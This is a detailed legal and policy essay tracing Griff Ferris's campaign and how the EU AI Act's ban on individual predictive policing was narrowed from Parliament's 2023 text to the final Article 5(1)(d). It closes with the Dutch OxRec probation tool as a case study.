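# Griff Ferris and the EU AI Act's partial ban on predictive policing

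## The ban Ferris campaigned for and Parliament's vote of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a broad ban on AI systems that predict crime. That December, Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a version of the EU's AI Act that bans some predictions about individuals but none about places. Griff Ferris, who had campaigned for the full ban since 2021, called the partial ban "a small victory" in Fair Trials' *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems*.

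Fair Trials is an international organisation that campaigns for fair and equal criminal justice systems. Ferris led its work on AI, according to Goldsmiths, a London university where he ran a workshop. Before joining Fair Trials, he worked at Big Brother Watch, a British group, investigating how the state, the police and private companies used technology and data. He was Legal and Policy Officer at Fair Trials in 2021 and Senior Legal and Policy Officer by May 2023. He later became a researcher at Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation in London, and was still demanding a ban in its *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025).

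### People, places and two kinds of legal treatment

Predictive policing uses data and statistical or AI models to estimate who may commit a crime or where crime may happen, so that police can act beforehand. Person-based tools, such as ProKid, score individuals. The Dutch police have used ProKid since 2011 to place children in one of four risk categories, with red for "critical danger", based on police records of their address, household and every contact with the police, even as a victim or witness. The state criminal police of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany use a place-based tool, SKALA, which makes forecasts about areas rather than named people. Both tools are case studies in Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* (2021), the report behind the campaign.

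The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the dispute over predictive policing was about whether to class it as prohibited or high-risk. Police have to stop any use of AI that Article 5 of the Act prohibits. They can still use a high-risk system, but they and its makers take on duties such as risk management, human oversight, documentation and registration. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 and put predictive policing in the high-risk group, as Computer Weekly reported in *NGO Fair Trials calls on EU to ban predictive policing systems* (2021). Ferris wanted it moved to the prohibited list.

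Only the EU's legislators, Parliament and the Council of member states' governments, could change the Commission's proposal. Each adopts its own position on a proposal, and their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on a single text. A vote in Parliament before the trilogues sets what its negotiators will ask for.

### The case for prohibition, and the case against

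Ferris's argument starts from the premise that police databases show which offences, districts and groups the police chose to pursue, not how much crime occurs. Fair Trials' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems* (2022) calls such data "merely a record of law enforcement". Fair Trials argued that ProKid, for example, actually estimates how likely a child is to appear in police records in connection with a crime. A child on a heavily patrolled street is more likely to appear in them than a child who behaves the same way where there are fewer patrols.

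A model trained on such records will repeat any discrimination in them. West Midlands Police in England fed stop-and-search data into its prediction tool, and Fair Trials says British police consistently use stop and search in a discriminatory way. Durham's police used area codes and commercial marketing profiles, which can both be proxies for race or poverty. Officers then follow the forecasts back to the same people and districts, where they create more records.

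Ferris also objected on principle, because someone whom a system marks as a future offender may face surveillance, searches or arrest before doing anything wrong. He said in Fair Trials' *AI Act* that punishing people for predicted behaviour is "completely incompatible with the fundamental right to be presumed innocent". For both reasons, he rejected the Commission's approach. "Putting safeguards or oversight in place is not sufficient," he told the press when Fair Trials launched its call for a ban.

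The premise about data only partly supports the conclusion. A supporter of regulation can reply that independent testing might catch biased systems, and Fair Trials itself asked for such testing of other AI in criminal justice. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, answered one version of this reply. The Commission's proposal required high-quality training data, but she told Computer Weekly that the police would consider their own operational data high-quality. That is a good objection to letting police forces assess themselves, but it is less clear that it rules out independent testing. In 2021 Fair Trials called it "questionable" whether any such system could avoid discriminatory results. The case studies support that cautious wording better than they support a claim about every possible system.

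The case for a ban rests more on the presumption of innocence than on discrimination, because the presumption does not depend on bias or error. A perfectly accurate forecast would still be about something the person has not done. Lawyers might object that the presumption protects people facing a criminal charge, and that watching someone does not convict them. Fair Trials replied by describing what happens to the people on the lists. Police follow the young men whom Amsterdam's Top600 programme profiles, fine and arrest them, raid their homes and visit their younger siblings. The presumption applies less well to predictions about places. A street has no right to be presumed innocent, even if the people whom officers stop there do, so the case against crime maps has to rest mostly on discrimination.

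The argument for predictive policing is that it helps police use scarce time well. The European Commission makes this argument in paragraph 190 of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret the finished law. It writes that systems that help police plan deployments, monitor high-risk situations and choose whom to check could let forces, especially those with few resources, work more efficiently and deter offences rather than react to them. In the same paragraph, the Commission concedes that historical data may reinforce bias, that a model may overlook crucial facts about a person, and that public trust may suffer.

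The Commission cites OxRec, a Dutch probation tool, as its example, along with a study validating the tool's predictions of violent reoffending. Such a study can show that forecasts match later events, but not that acting on them prevented any crime. Fair Trials' evidence included an evaluation of ProKid, which found that the tool had assigned a third of children to the wrong risk level. Fair Trials also reported, in *Key EU Parliament votes tomorrow on major AI law*, that several forces in the United States and Britain had dropped predictive systems, mostly because they did not work. None of this settles whether a better system could help a stretched police force. Even if one could, the efficiency argument would still have to overcome the objection that such systems undermine the presumption of innocence, which better forecasts do not answer.

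### From the 2021 report to the plenary

Fair Trials published *Automating Injustice* on 9 September 2021 and called for a ban on AI that assesses "people's risk or likelihood" of criminal behaviour. The report had a chapter on areas and locations, but the formal demand referred to people.

The campaign had an early success within a month, when members of the European Parliament (MEPs) voted 377 to 248 for a committee report on AI in criminal matters that opposed police use of AI to predict behaviour from past conduct, group membership or location. The report was not binding, and Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI* quotes Ferris calling it "a first step towards a ban". Two weeks later, however, MEPs backed a wider mandate for Europol, the EU's police agency, that would let it develop AI tools for policing, as Computer Weekly noted in *EU lawmakers propose limited ban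 on predictive policing systems*.

On 1 March 2022 Fair Trials, EDRi and 43 other organisations asked Parliament, the Council and the national governments to put predictive systems on the prohibited list. The signatories included Human Rights Watch and the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe. Their statement, published in full in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*, objected to the profiling of areas as well as people. It also dropped the caution expressed in 2021 and said that "all such systems" would reinforce discrimination.

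The April 2022 draft gave the campaign half of this. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two rapporteurs (the MEPs steering the law through Parliament), proposed to ban "individual risk assessments of natural persons" that predict offending. They argued that predictive policing violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence and carries a particular risk of discrimination. In Fair Trials' *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI*, Ferris welcomed "a huge step towards protecting people and their rights". He also said the ban "must also extend" to systems that target areas, since these had the same effect. Fair Trials and EDRi both criticised the omission of places. In *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the ban on individual assessments but wanted location-based and group-based prediction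 added.

Parliament broadened the wording of the ban over more than a year of internal negotiation. In May 2023 the two lead committees adopted the revised text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Ferris urged MEPs to "finish the job" in June.

Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its own record of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The vote covered all the amendments together, including those on face recognition, emotion recognition and general-purpose AI models, so the size of the majority is a poor guide to how many members cared about predictive policing.

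### What Parliament's text prohibited

Parliament put the ban in a new point (da) of Article 5, set out as Amendment 224 in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). The ban covered selling such a system, putting it into service or using it, so it applied to software companies as well as police forces.

The prohibition covered risk assessments of "natural persons or groups thereof", where "natural persons" means human beings as opposed to companies. By including groups, Parliament ruled out an argument that the rapporteurs' draft had left some room for. The draft referred to individual assessments, so the maker of a system that rates several people together, such as the supposed members of a gang, could have argued that nobody had received an individual score.

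Parliament's text covered systems that estimate a person's risk of "offending or reoffending", so it applied to people with criminal records as well as those without. Tools used in sentencing and probation usually assess the risk of reoffending, and Fair Trials had examined one in that field, the Catalan justice department's RisCanvi. The text also covered predicting whether a "criminal or administrative offence" would occur. Administrative offences are breaches that authorities penalise outside the criminal law, and Parliament's explanatory recital mentions systems that predict fraud. Fair Trials left out the words "or administrative" when it reprinted the ban, which made the text look slightly narrower than it was.

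The remaining phrases dealt with what a prediction is based on. Parliament named profiling, meaning the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as behaviour, reliability or movements. It also named personality traits and characteristics, "including the person's location". An address can stand in for ethnicity or income, as the area codes in Durham did, and the phrase prevented developers from treating it as neutral. It was less clear whether the phrase also covered crime maps, which need not score individuals.

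The list also included "past criminal behaviour", so Parliament's text banned forecasts based on a criminal record like any others. Defenders of prediction would probably most want to keep this input, since a conviction records something a person has done. The text extended to the past behaviour "of natural persons or groups", which matters for tools like ProKid, which assess children partly by what their relatives and friends have done.

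Parliament's version did not include the word "solely", which appears in the final law. A prediction fell under the ban if it was based on profiling or on one of the other listed grounds. A police force could not have escaped the ban just by adding another source of data, because the prediction would still have been based partly on the profile. Courts might have had to decide how large a part was enough. Parliament also attached no exception to this ban, though it included exceptions elsewhere in the same article, for example for some searches of recorded footage with a judge's permission.

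The recital's reasons for the ban were close to Ferris's own: such systems carried a particular risk of discrimination and violated human dignity and the presumption of innocence. "This is a historic result," Ferris said in Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law*. He added that the ban "will protect people" and that Parliament had made clear such systems "must not be used in Europe".

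The second of those claims was a fair reading of the text, but the first was premature because MEPs had adopted only a negotiating position. The minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act ***I (vote)* (2023) show that Tudorache asked right after the vote for the file to go back to committee for talks with the other institutions, and that Parliament agreed. The vote did not require any police force to stop using a system. The governments had not yet accepted any of point (da), and the first trilogue session was due that same evening, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

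## How negotiations with governments narrowed the ban

The governments' negotiating position, which the Council adopted unanimously in December 2022, did not ban predictive policing. It left predictive systems in the high-risk group, where the Commission had put them. Over six months of trilogues, the governments agreed to a narrow ban, and Parliament gave up much of point (da) to get it.

### What the governments wanted

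Ambassadors of the 27 member states prepare the Council's decisions in a committee called Coreper, which meets in private. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes minutes of its meetings on the AI Act, which the journalism group Investigate Europe obtained. In October 2023 Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". A month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban. On 29 November the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia were "generally critical" of extending the Act's prohibitions to law enforcement.

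Spain's view mattered more than most because Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023. Its officials drafted the compromises and negotiated with Parliament on behalf of all the governments. Spain also used predictive algorithms itself. Maggiore and colleagues write that only Spain and the Netherlands admitted to using them, although police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had a predictive policing system called SKALA.

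In the passages that the journalists quote, the ambassadors say that prediction helps the police, but nobody offers evidence for this or answers the objection about the presumption of innocence. The presidency gave no fuller argument in writing when it told the ambassadors in November that police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work".

Police forces had also lobbied the governments. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* recounts that in May 2022 Europe's police chiefs publicly asked for exemptions from the Act. Less visibly, senior officers from the member states worked on the Council's position through an informal group, the European Clearing Board. According to a document Statewatch obtained, this lobbying led to "important changes in the Council position", which it lists as concerning the definition of AI, the classification of systems, biometrics,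 fingerprinting and the duty to publish which systems police use. Predictive policing is not on the list, so the document is weak evidence about this ban, although it is good evidence that police influenced the Council.

The governments' initial positions differed. In January 2023, Germany leaned towards the stricter line on predictive policing taken by Parliament's rapporteurs, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*, which drew on reporting by the news site Euractiv. By November, however, the presidency was telling ambassadors that it knew member states had "very limited flexibilities" on prohibitions.

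### The presidency's first draft

The fourth trilogue, on 24 October, ended without agreement on the prohibitions. A month later, the presidency sent ambassadors its draft for the final round in a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency offered to ban individual predictive policing "in a limited and targeted way".

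The draft clause would have prohibited using AI to predict a person's criminal behaviour "based solely on the output of that system, infringing fundamental or civil rights". This wording is confusing because any prediction by an AI system is its output. The drafters presumably meant that police should not act on the output alone, but the clause does not mention any action. The condition about rights would also have required someone to show an infringement before the ban applied, although a ban is meant to prevent infringements. According to a comment beside the clause, predictive policing "would remain high-risk" in most cases.

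A few days later, Fair Trials, Access Now, Amnesty International and other organisations wrote to the governments' representatives, asking them to make the Act "an instrument of protection" (*Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act*, European Network Against Racism, 2023). The ambassadors gave the presidency its final negotiating mandate on 29 November and 1 December.

### The final session

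The last trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the first sitting lasted 22 hours and produced a provisional agreement on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. An official who was in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted and did not start on the prohibitions until six in the morning.

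The prohibitions and the exceptions for police then took up the second sitting, Maximilian Henning reported in *The Member States' Wish List* for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Parliament wanted more prohibitions, while the governments wanted more exemptions. Citing Euractiv, Henning wrote that the Council's list of demands divided Parliament. Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party was in government in Spain, seem to have supported the list for a time. Benifei, the other rapporteur and also a Social Democrat, opposed it. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions.

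On the last day, campaigners used EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) to accuse the governments of "extremist demands" and of wanting police to be able to discriminate by race, religion and political views through predictive policing and biometric categorisation. The Council's list supports the charge about categorisation, since it would have let police use biometric systems to sort people by race or political opinion where those characteristics were directly linked to a specific crime or threat. The charge about predictive policing goes too far, because the Council's clause gave police no new power to discriminate. It would, however, have left them free to use systems that the campaigners considered discriminatory.

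### The Council's proposal

Netzpolitik.org published the Council's list in full. The clause on predictive policing would have prohibited using AI to place someone under criminal investigation "solely based on the prediction of the AI system". The ban would have applied only if the police lacked a reasonable suspicion based on objective and verifiable facts and no one had made a "meaningful human assessment of that prediction".

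Because of the word "and", police would have broken the rule only if both safeguards were missing. Under the AI Act, an officer who studied a prediction properly could therefore have opened an investigation without reasonable suspicion, though national law might still have prevented it.

The clause was also narrow in what it forbade, since police can watch people, stop them in the street or visit their homes without opening a criminal investigation. It probably would not have affected the home visits under Amsterdam's Top600 programme or ProKid's scoring of children. Police forces also seem unlikely to open an investigation based on a computer's prediction that no one has looked at.

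In the same document, the Council classed any police system as high-risk if it assesses a person's risk of "offending or reoffending", or predicts offences from profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour. Parliament had used nearly the same words when it moved these systems from the high-risk list to the prohibited list. The Council proposed to move them back.

### The three wordings compared

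| | Parliament's text (June 2023) | Council's proposal (December 2023) | Final Article 5(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act forbidden** | Selling, putting into service or using AI to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, or to predict a criminal or administrative offence | Using AI to place someone under criminal investigation | Selling, putting into service for this purpose or using AI to assess or predict the risk of someone committing a criminal offence |
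| **Who is protected** | Individuals and groups | Individuals | Individuals |
| **Basis of the prediction** | Profiling; personality traits and characteristics, including location; past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups | Any processing of personal data | Profiling; personality traits and characteristics |
| **"Solely"** | Absent | Limits the ban to investigations that rest solely on the prediction | Limits the ban to predictions that rest solely on profiling or on traits and characteristics |
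| **Human assessment** | No exception | The ban applies only if there is no meaningful human assessment and no reasonable suspicion | The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime |

Like Parliament's version, the final text bans the risk assessment itself, whatever the police do with it afterwards. It covers companies that sell such a system as well as police forces that use it. It keeps profiling and personality traits from Parliament's list but drops groups, location, past criminal behaviour and administrative offences.

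The limits on the ban are closer to the Council's wording. "Solely" came from the Council, though the negotiators moved it from the decision to investigate to the basis of the prediction. The Council's proposal also contained the "objective and verifiable facts" and the human assessment, but the negotiators tightened the assessment requirement in Parliament's favor. The final text requires the human assessment to already rest on facts that link the person to a crime, whereas under the Council's proposal a human assessment of the prediction was enough to avoid the ban, even if it came afterward and without evidence.

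The presidency played down these differences when it presented the result to the ambassadors on 26 January 2024. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it described a "limited and targeted ban" whose wording had been "slightly modified". "Slightly" seems to understate the change, since neither of the Council drafts that became public covered selling a predictive system.

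### One tool under the three texts

Suppose a police force buys software that scores named residents of a district for their risk of committing burglary, using only their age, nationality, address and type of car. At first the force relies on the scores alone. Later an officer reviews each score.

Parliament's text prohibits the tool in both cases. The scores are profiling, and an address is the kind of location data the text mentions. Both the company that sells the software and the force that uses it break the law. Having an officer review the scores makes no difference, because the text has no exception for human review.

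Under the Council's proposal, a police force may score everyone in its district for their risk of offending. It breaks the rule only if it opens a criminal investigation into a resident because of the score, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful review. The ban does not apply if officers follow the residents with the highest scores or repeatedly stop their cars. The force may also open investigations based on the scores if an officer properly reviews each one.

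The final text prohibits the tool when the force relies on it alone, even if no officer ever acts on a score, because the scores are based solely on the residents' characteristics. The later review does not bring the tool within the exclusion if the officer has only the score and the same four details, none of which links a resident to a burglary. The exclusion could apply if the officer already had evidence of such a link, such as a witness's report of seeing the resident's car outside a burgled house, and used the software to support an assessment of that evidence.

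For this tool, the final text has nearly the same result as Parliament's. But if the company added previous convictions to the data, Parliament's text would still prohibit the tool, while under the final text the company could argue that the score is no longer based "solely" on profiling or traits.

### The first verdicts

The institutions announced the deal in December 2023 without publishing its text, so nobody outside the negotiations could make this comparison then. The Council's press release mentioned only a ban on "some cases of predictive policing for individuals". Anna Pingen's summary for the law journal *eucrim* left predictive policing out of its list of prohibitions. The agreed text leaked in late January, as the law firm Heuking noted at the time.

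Ferris was therefore responding to an outline of the law when he called the partial ban "a small victory". He said it went some way towards acknowledging the harm of these systems, but found it "disappointing" that the EU had missed the chance to ban them fully. He also said the Act "ultimately panders to police, government and industry". He specifically objected to police exemptions from transparency rules and to the national security exemption, which France had pushed for. Fair Trials added that the ban left out the geographic systems that police use widely across Europe, and warned that the full text might reveal further loopholes.

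Fair Trials also said that an early Council compromise was so vague that it would not have prohibited any of the discriminatory systems in use in Europe. The European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* includes a 9 December post in which Daniel Leufer of Access Now made much the same point about the latest leaked version. Neither said which draft they meant. "Vague" fits the November draft, which referred to infringing rights without explanation, better than the later proposal, which is fairly precise and very narrow. The claim that no existing system would have been banned is plausible for the later proposal too, because police are likely to open investigations in the way it describes only rarely. The claim does not apply to the final text, which forbids the risk assessment itself.

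Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, thought the exceptions made the restrictions on predictive policing "look like Swiss cheese". He told Gizmodo, in *It Sure Looks Like Governments Want to Let AI Surveillance Run Wild* (2023), that much would still depend on technical details and enforcement.

### When the human-assessment exclusion entered the text

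Ferris later called the human-assessment exclusion a late addition, and the Council's papers support this. Neither Parliament's text nor the presidency's draft of 24 November contains it. The Council's proposal in the final trilogue contains its main elements, but as conditions for the ban to apply. The exclusion itself is in the compromise that the presidency sent to ambassadors on 26 January 2024.

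The negotiators probably agreed on the exclusion between 6 and 8 December. The presidency told the ambassadors that the January text reflected the deal reached on those days, and that experts had since been bringing the recitals into line with articles already agreed. But the presidency was a party to the talks, and there was no public text from 8 December to check its account against. Henning had expected experts to settle some points after the political deal, so the exclusion may date from January instead. Either way, it came more than five months after Parliament's vote, when campaigners had little or no chance to contest its wording.

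### Adoption and application

The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024 with few last-minute changes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Parliament adopted it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules were due to apply two years later, but the prohibitions, including the ban on individual crime prediction, have applied since 2 February 2025.

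## What the final ban on individual risk assessment covers

The Commission published its guidelines on the prohibitions two days after the ban began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Police in much of Europe had no version in their own language until 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

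### The conditions

Article 5(1)(d) applies only when three conditions are met. The AI system must assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence. It must do so based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Someone must also market the system, put it into service for this purpose or use it. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls this "a high threshold".

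The legislators explained the ban in the Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 42* page. In line with the presumption of innocence, people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". A prediction cannot rest only on characteristics such as people's nationality, where they were born or live, how many children they have, how much debt they owe or what type of car they drive. The Commission treats this list as open-ended.

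One phrase in the recital is looser than the article. It says people should not be judged on such predictions "without a reasonable suspicion" and "without human assessment thereof", which resembles the Council's proposal in the last trilogue. A police lawyer could cite the "and" to argue that human review alone is enough. That argument should fail, because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and the article requires more than human review.

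The ban can cover private users as well as police forces and their suppliers. It applies to a bank that has a legal duty to screen customers for money laundering, though the European Commission expects that banks following the anti-money-laundering rules will not breach it. The ban does not apply to a shop or insurer that profiles customers to protect its own business, provided that its purpose is not to predict a specific crime.

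The prediction can come at any stage, from preventing crime to preparing a prisoner for release, but it has to concern a human being and a criminal offence. The ban doesn't cover software that looks for tax fraud by companies, although the ban might apply when the software assesses a sole trader, because it is then profiling a person.

Because the ban is limited to criminal offences, a tax authority could try to keep a prohibited tool largely unchanged by calling its checks administrative. The Commission describes an authority that runs every taxpayer's return through an AI tool to find possible tax crimes, using dual nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque inferred variables. It considers this normally prohibited, but says that AI used in an administrative investigation of tax irregularities is outside the ban, even if the authority might gather information about crimes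 along the way. The label would not bind the EU's Court, which applies its own concept of a criminal offence, but somebody would have to bring a case.

Profiling can also start from a group. If a system compares a resident with a profile of the typical burglar, built from old case files, and reports a match, it has profiled that resident, and the ban may apply. The profile alone makes no prediction about any particular person. According to the Commission, scoring many people at once does not take a system outside the ban, because the ban protects each individual whose risk the system predicts. This reading restores some of the coverage lost when negotiators deleted "groups" from Parliament's text.

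### What "solely" lets through

The Commission's plainest example of a prohibited system is one that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Such a system could fall outside the ban if it also used other information, because its assessment would no longer rest "solely" on profiling or traits. To prevent evasion, the Commission says this information must be "real, substantial and meaningful". It suggests that objective, verifiable facts established beforehand are most likely to qualify.

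Adding a token variable would therefore not exempt the terrorism tool from the ban. It is less clear whether adding a criminal record would. The definition of profiling suggests not, because it covers any automated use of personal data to predict someone's behaviour, and convictions are personal data just as addresses are, so a score that a computer calculates from convictions is still solely profiling. On that reading, only something outside the calculation, such as an officer's own evidence, could exempt the tool.

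The rest of the Act supports a narrower reading of the ban. Its list of high-risk systems mentions past criminal behaviour separately from profiling and personality traits, as Parliament's ban did, but the negotiators left past criminal behaviour out of Article 5. The Commission's examples also support this reading. The Commission places a customs tool outside the ban even though it may process an importer's criminal record for drug trafficking, because the prediction rests on "objective and verifiable information" about the goods and the trader's past involvement in crime.

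Convictions arguably deserve different treatment, because a conviction is a court's finding about what a person did, and under the recital, people should be judged on what they do. The case is much weaker for police records of stops and other contacts. Anyone can verify that an entry exists, but Fair Trials originally complained that such entries mostly show whom the police chose to look at. The Commission's examples do not settle whether these records count as objective facts. If they do, a police force could take many person-based tools out of the ban using data it already holds.

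### The dispute over human assessment

The last phrase of Article 5(1)(d) exempts AI only if the human assessment it supports is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" with a direct link to a crime. In the Commission's example, police already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery and have evidence that they took part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. To investigate this suspicion, officers then use AI to combine crime forecasts for particular places with number-plate readings of the suspects' vehicles.

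In *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a Statewatch report on police technology in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, Ferris and Sofia Lyall (2025) write that the exclusion "effectively renders the ban meaningless", because police can simply state, "as they already do", that their systems support human assessment. They make the same complaint about the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police. The Directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, but they argue that a force can always claim an officer made the decision.

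They are right that a test of human involvement alone would ban very little, since an officer is usually involved between a risk score and an arrest. But the exclusion also requires facts, and they overlook this requirement in their argument even though they quote it in full. Describing a score as "support" does not supply those facts, as with the burglary software in the previous section.

The Commission also reads the clause this way. In its guidelines, it treats the factual basis as a requirement in addition to human involvement (paragraph 206) and says that police typically already have a reasonable suspicion in such cases (paragraph 201). It adds that the people who oversee an exempted police system must be competent to interpret its output and have the authority to stop using the system (paragraph 204).

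The Commission also draws on *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about screening airline passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive on passenger data prohibits adverse decisions based solely on automated processing. In the Commission's summary, the Court required a person to review every match individually by non-automated means. The reviewer must use objective criteria to decide whether the passenger might really be involved in such crimes, and must prevent discriminatory results. However, the judgment interprets a different law, and the Commission says only that it "may also be relevant" here.

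So "meaningless" misdescribes the text of the ban, though it is more plausible as a prediction about enforcement. A police force first judges for itself whether it has enough facts, and the person it scores may never learn of the score. Ferris and Lyall point out that people can complain to a national authority but that the Act does not oblige the authority to offer a remedy. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that sellers and users will have to document their reasoning, which an authority could then check.

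Some of the Commission's own examples also weaken the factual requirement. In one, software classifies a person's behaviour in a crowd as a sign that they are about to commit a crime, and a human reviews the result before anyone acts on it. The software's assessment comes first, whereas the Act requires a human assessment that "already" has a factual basis. The Commission could answer that the software is judging what the person is doing, so its assessment does not rest "solely" on traits. That may be a good reason to permit the system, but it does not show that the system meets the terms of the human-assessment exclusion, which is where the Commission lists the example.

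Another example is a judge deciding whether to order pretrial detention for someone accused of a serious crime. The Commission would let the judge use a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on "age group, social behaviour, income, and employment status". Income and employment seem to be the same kind of information as level of debt, which Recital 42 mentions. The judge presumably has evidence about the alleged crime, but the tool predicts whether the accused would commit a different one if released.

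This seems to mean that facts about one crime can justify using AI to predict another. On that reading, the ban mainly protects people with no convictions whom the authorities do not yet suspect of anything. The Court might read the exclusion more strictly, because "the involvement of a person in a criminal activity" is an odd way to describe what a defendant might do in the future.

### Prisoners and children

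The Commission also permits a tool that helps decide whether a prisoner should get early release. The profile may only support a human assessment of facts about past offences and of behaviour relevant to rehabilitation. This is easier to defend than the pre-trial example, because a court has already convicted the prisoner and staff have observed their conduct. Parliament's text, which covered reoffending and past criminal behaviour, had no such exception for the tool.

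The Commission's example closest to Ferris's campaign is a police tool that assesses children's risk of "future violent and property offending" through their relationships with other people. A child can get a higher score because a sibling or friend has one, and the parents' risk levels can count too. Police then register and monitor the children and refer them to youth services. The Commission considers the tool "likely to fall under the prohibition".

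The Commission does not name the tool, but its description closely matches the Dutch police's ProKid. One difference is that ProKid also used the child's own contacts with the police, and a force might argue that these are the "real, substantial and meaningful" elements that exempt the tool from the ban. That argument looks weak where the child was a victim or a witness, since the record then links the child only to someone else's crime. It is stronger where police had evidence that the child committed an offence. Even so, the Commission's example of what the law forbids closely resembles one of the campaign's main examples, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the ban has no effect.

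### OxRec

OxRec, the Dutch probation tool that the Commission cites elsewhere in its guidelines, is a harder case. It uses thirteen characteristics, including age, sex and substance misuse, to estimate the probability that someone will reoffend within two years, and labels the risk low, medium or high. Probation officers have to complete it for every suspect or offender they advise on, and their reports go to prosecutors and judges. Officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

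Those figures come from *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published in February 2026. The inspectors also applied Article 5(1)(d) to OxRec. They thought it met the definition of a prohibited system at first sight, because it uses profiling to predict whether people will commit offences. But they concluded that the exclusion applied, because a probation officer makes the final risk assessment and does not rely solely on profiling.

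This is close to what Ferris and Lyall predicted. In that passage, the inspectors gave human involvement as their reason and did not ask whether the officer's assessment already rested on facts directly linked to a crime. They might well have reached the same result if they had, because OxRec deals with suspects and convicted people, and the Commission's pre-trial example suggests that it would accept this.

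The same inspectors doubted how much the human contributed. Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss. The podcast also included a suggestion that they could adjust their judgement if the tool's score was within a point or two of the next category. Officers see OxRec's result immediately before they enter their own conclusion, but they cannot see which factors produced it. Some said in interviews that the result counted as much as their own estimate and could decide doubtful cases.

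Officers' conclusions matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. This figure is weaker evidence than the podcast, because conclusions based on many of the same facts will often match anyway. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid could not establish what the officers would have concluded without the tool, and it reports that some officers felt free to depart from the result if they gave reasons.

OxRec had never worked as designed. Since 2018 the probation service's software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and everyone else. It also used the wrong value for drug problems and treated everyone as having no severe mental illness. The inspectors estimated that such faults put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, more often too low than too high, and about 6% for violent reoffending.

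The Dutch security publication Security Management and the Future of Privacy Forum both put the share of misjudged cases at about a quarter. The inspectors' own figure is lower and comes from a simulation of every possible combination of answers, so it does not count real people. Seena Fazel, who led the study that validated OxRec for Dutch use, argued in an NL Times article (2026) that the inspectors had overstated the effect, and cited a separate simulation of 100,000 individuals.

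None of this affects whether the ban applies. Neither the prohibition nor the exclusion mentions accuracy, so a tool can miscalculate for seven years and still fall outside Article 5 if an officer uses it to support an assessment already based on the facts the exclusion requires. Accuracy is covered by the duties on high-risk systems, and the inspectors say most of those duties would bind OxRec only from August 2030.

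Discrimination law may offer more protection here. The inspectors found that OxRec's neighbourhood score and income variable were probable proxies for race or nationality, and that the probation service had not met the strict conditions for using them. The government confirmed in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that home environment, income and education correlate with reoffending. These correlations may make the variables useful for prediction, but they do not link any particular person to a crime.

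The inspectors cleared OxRec under Article 5, but the probation service suspended it on 12 February 2026, the day their report came out, because of faults in the software and the risk of discrimination. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security told parliament that the aim was to bring OxRec back after improvements, because responsible use would make advice more efficient and consistent. The ministry expected to report on progress in the autumn.

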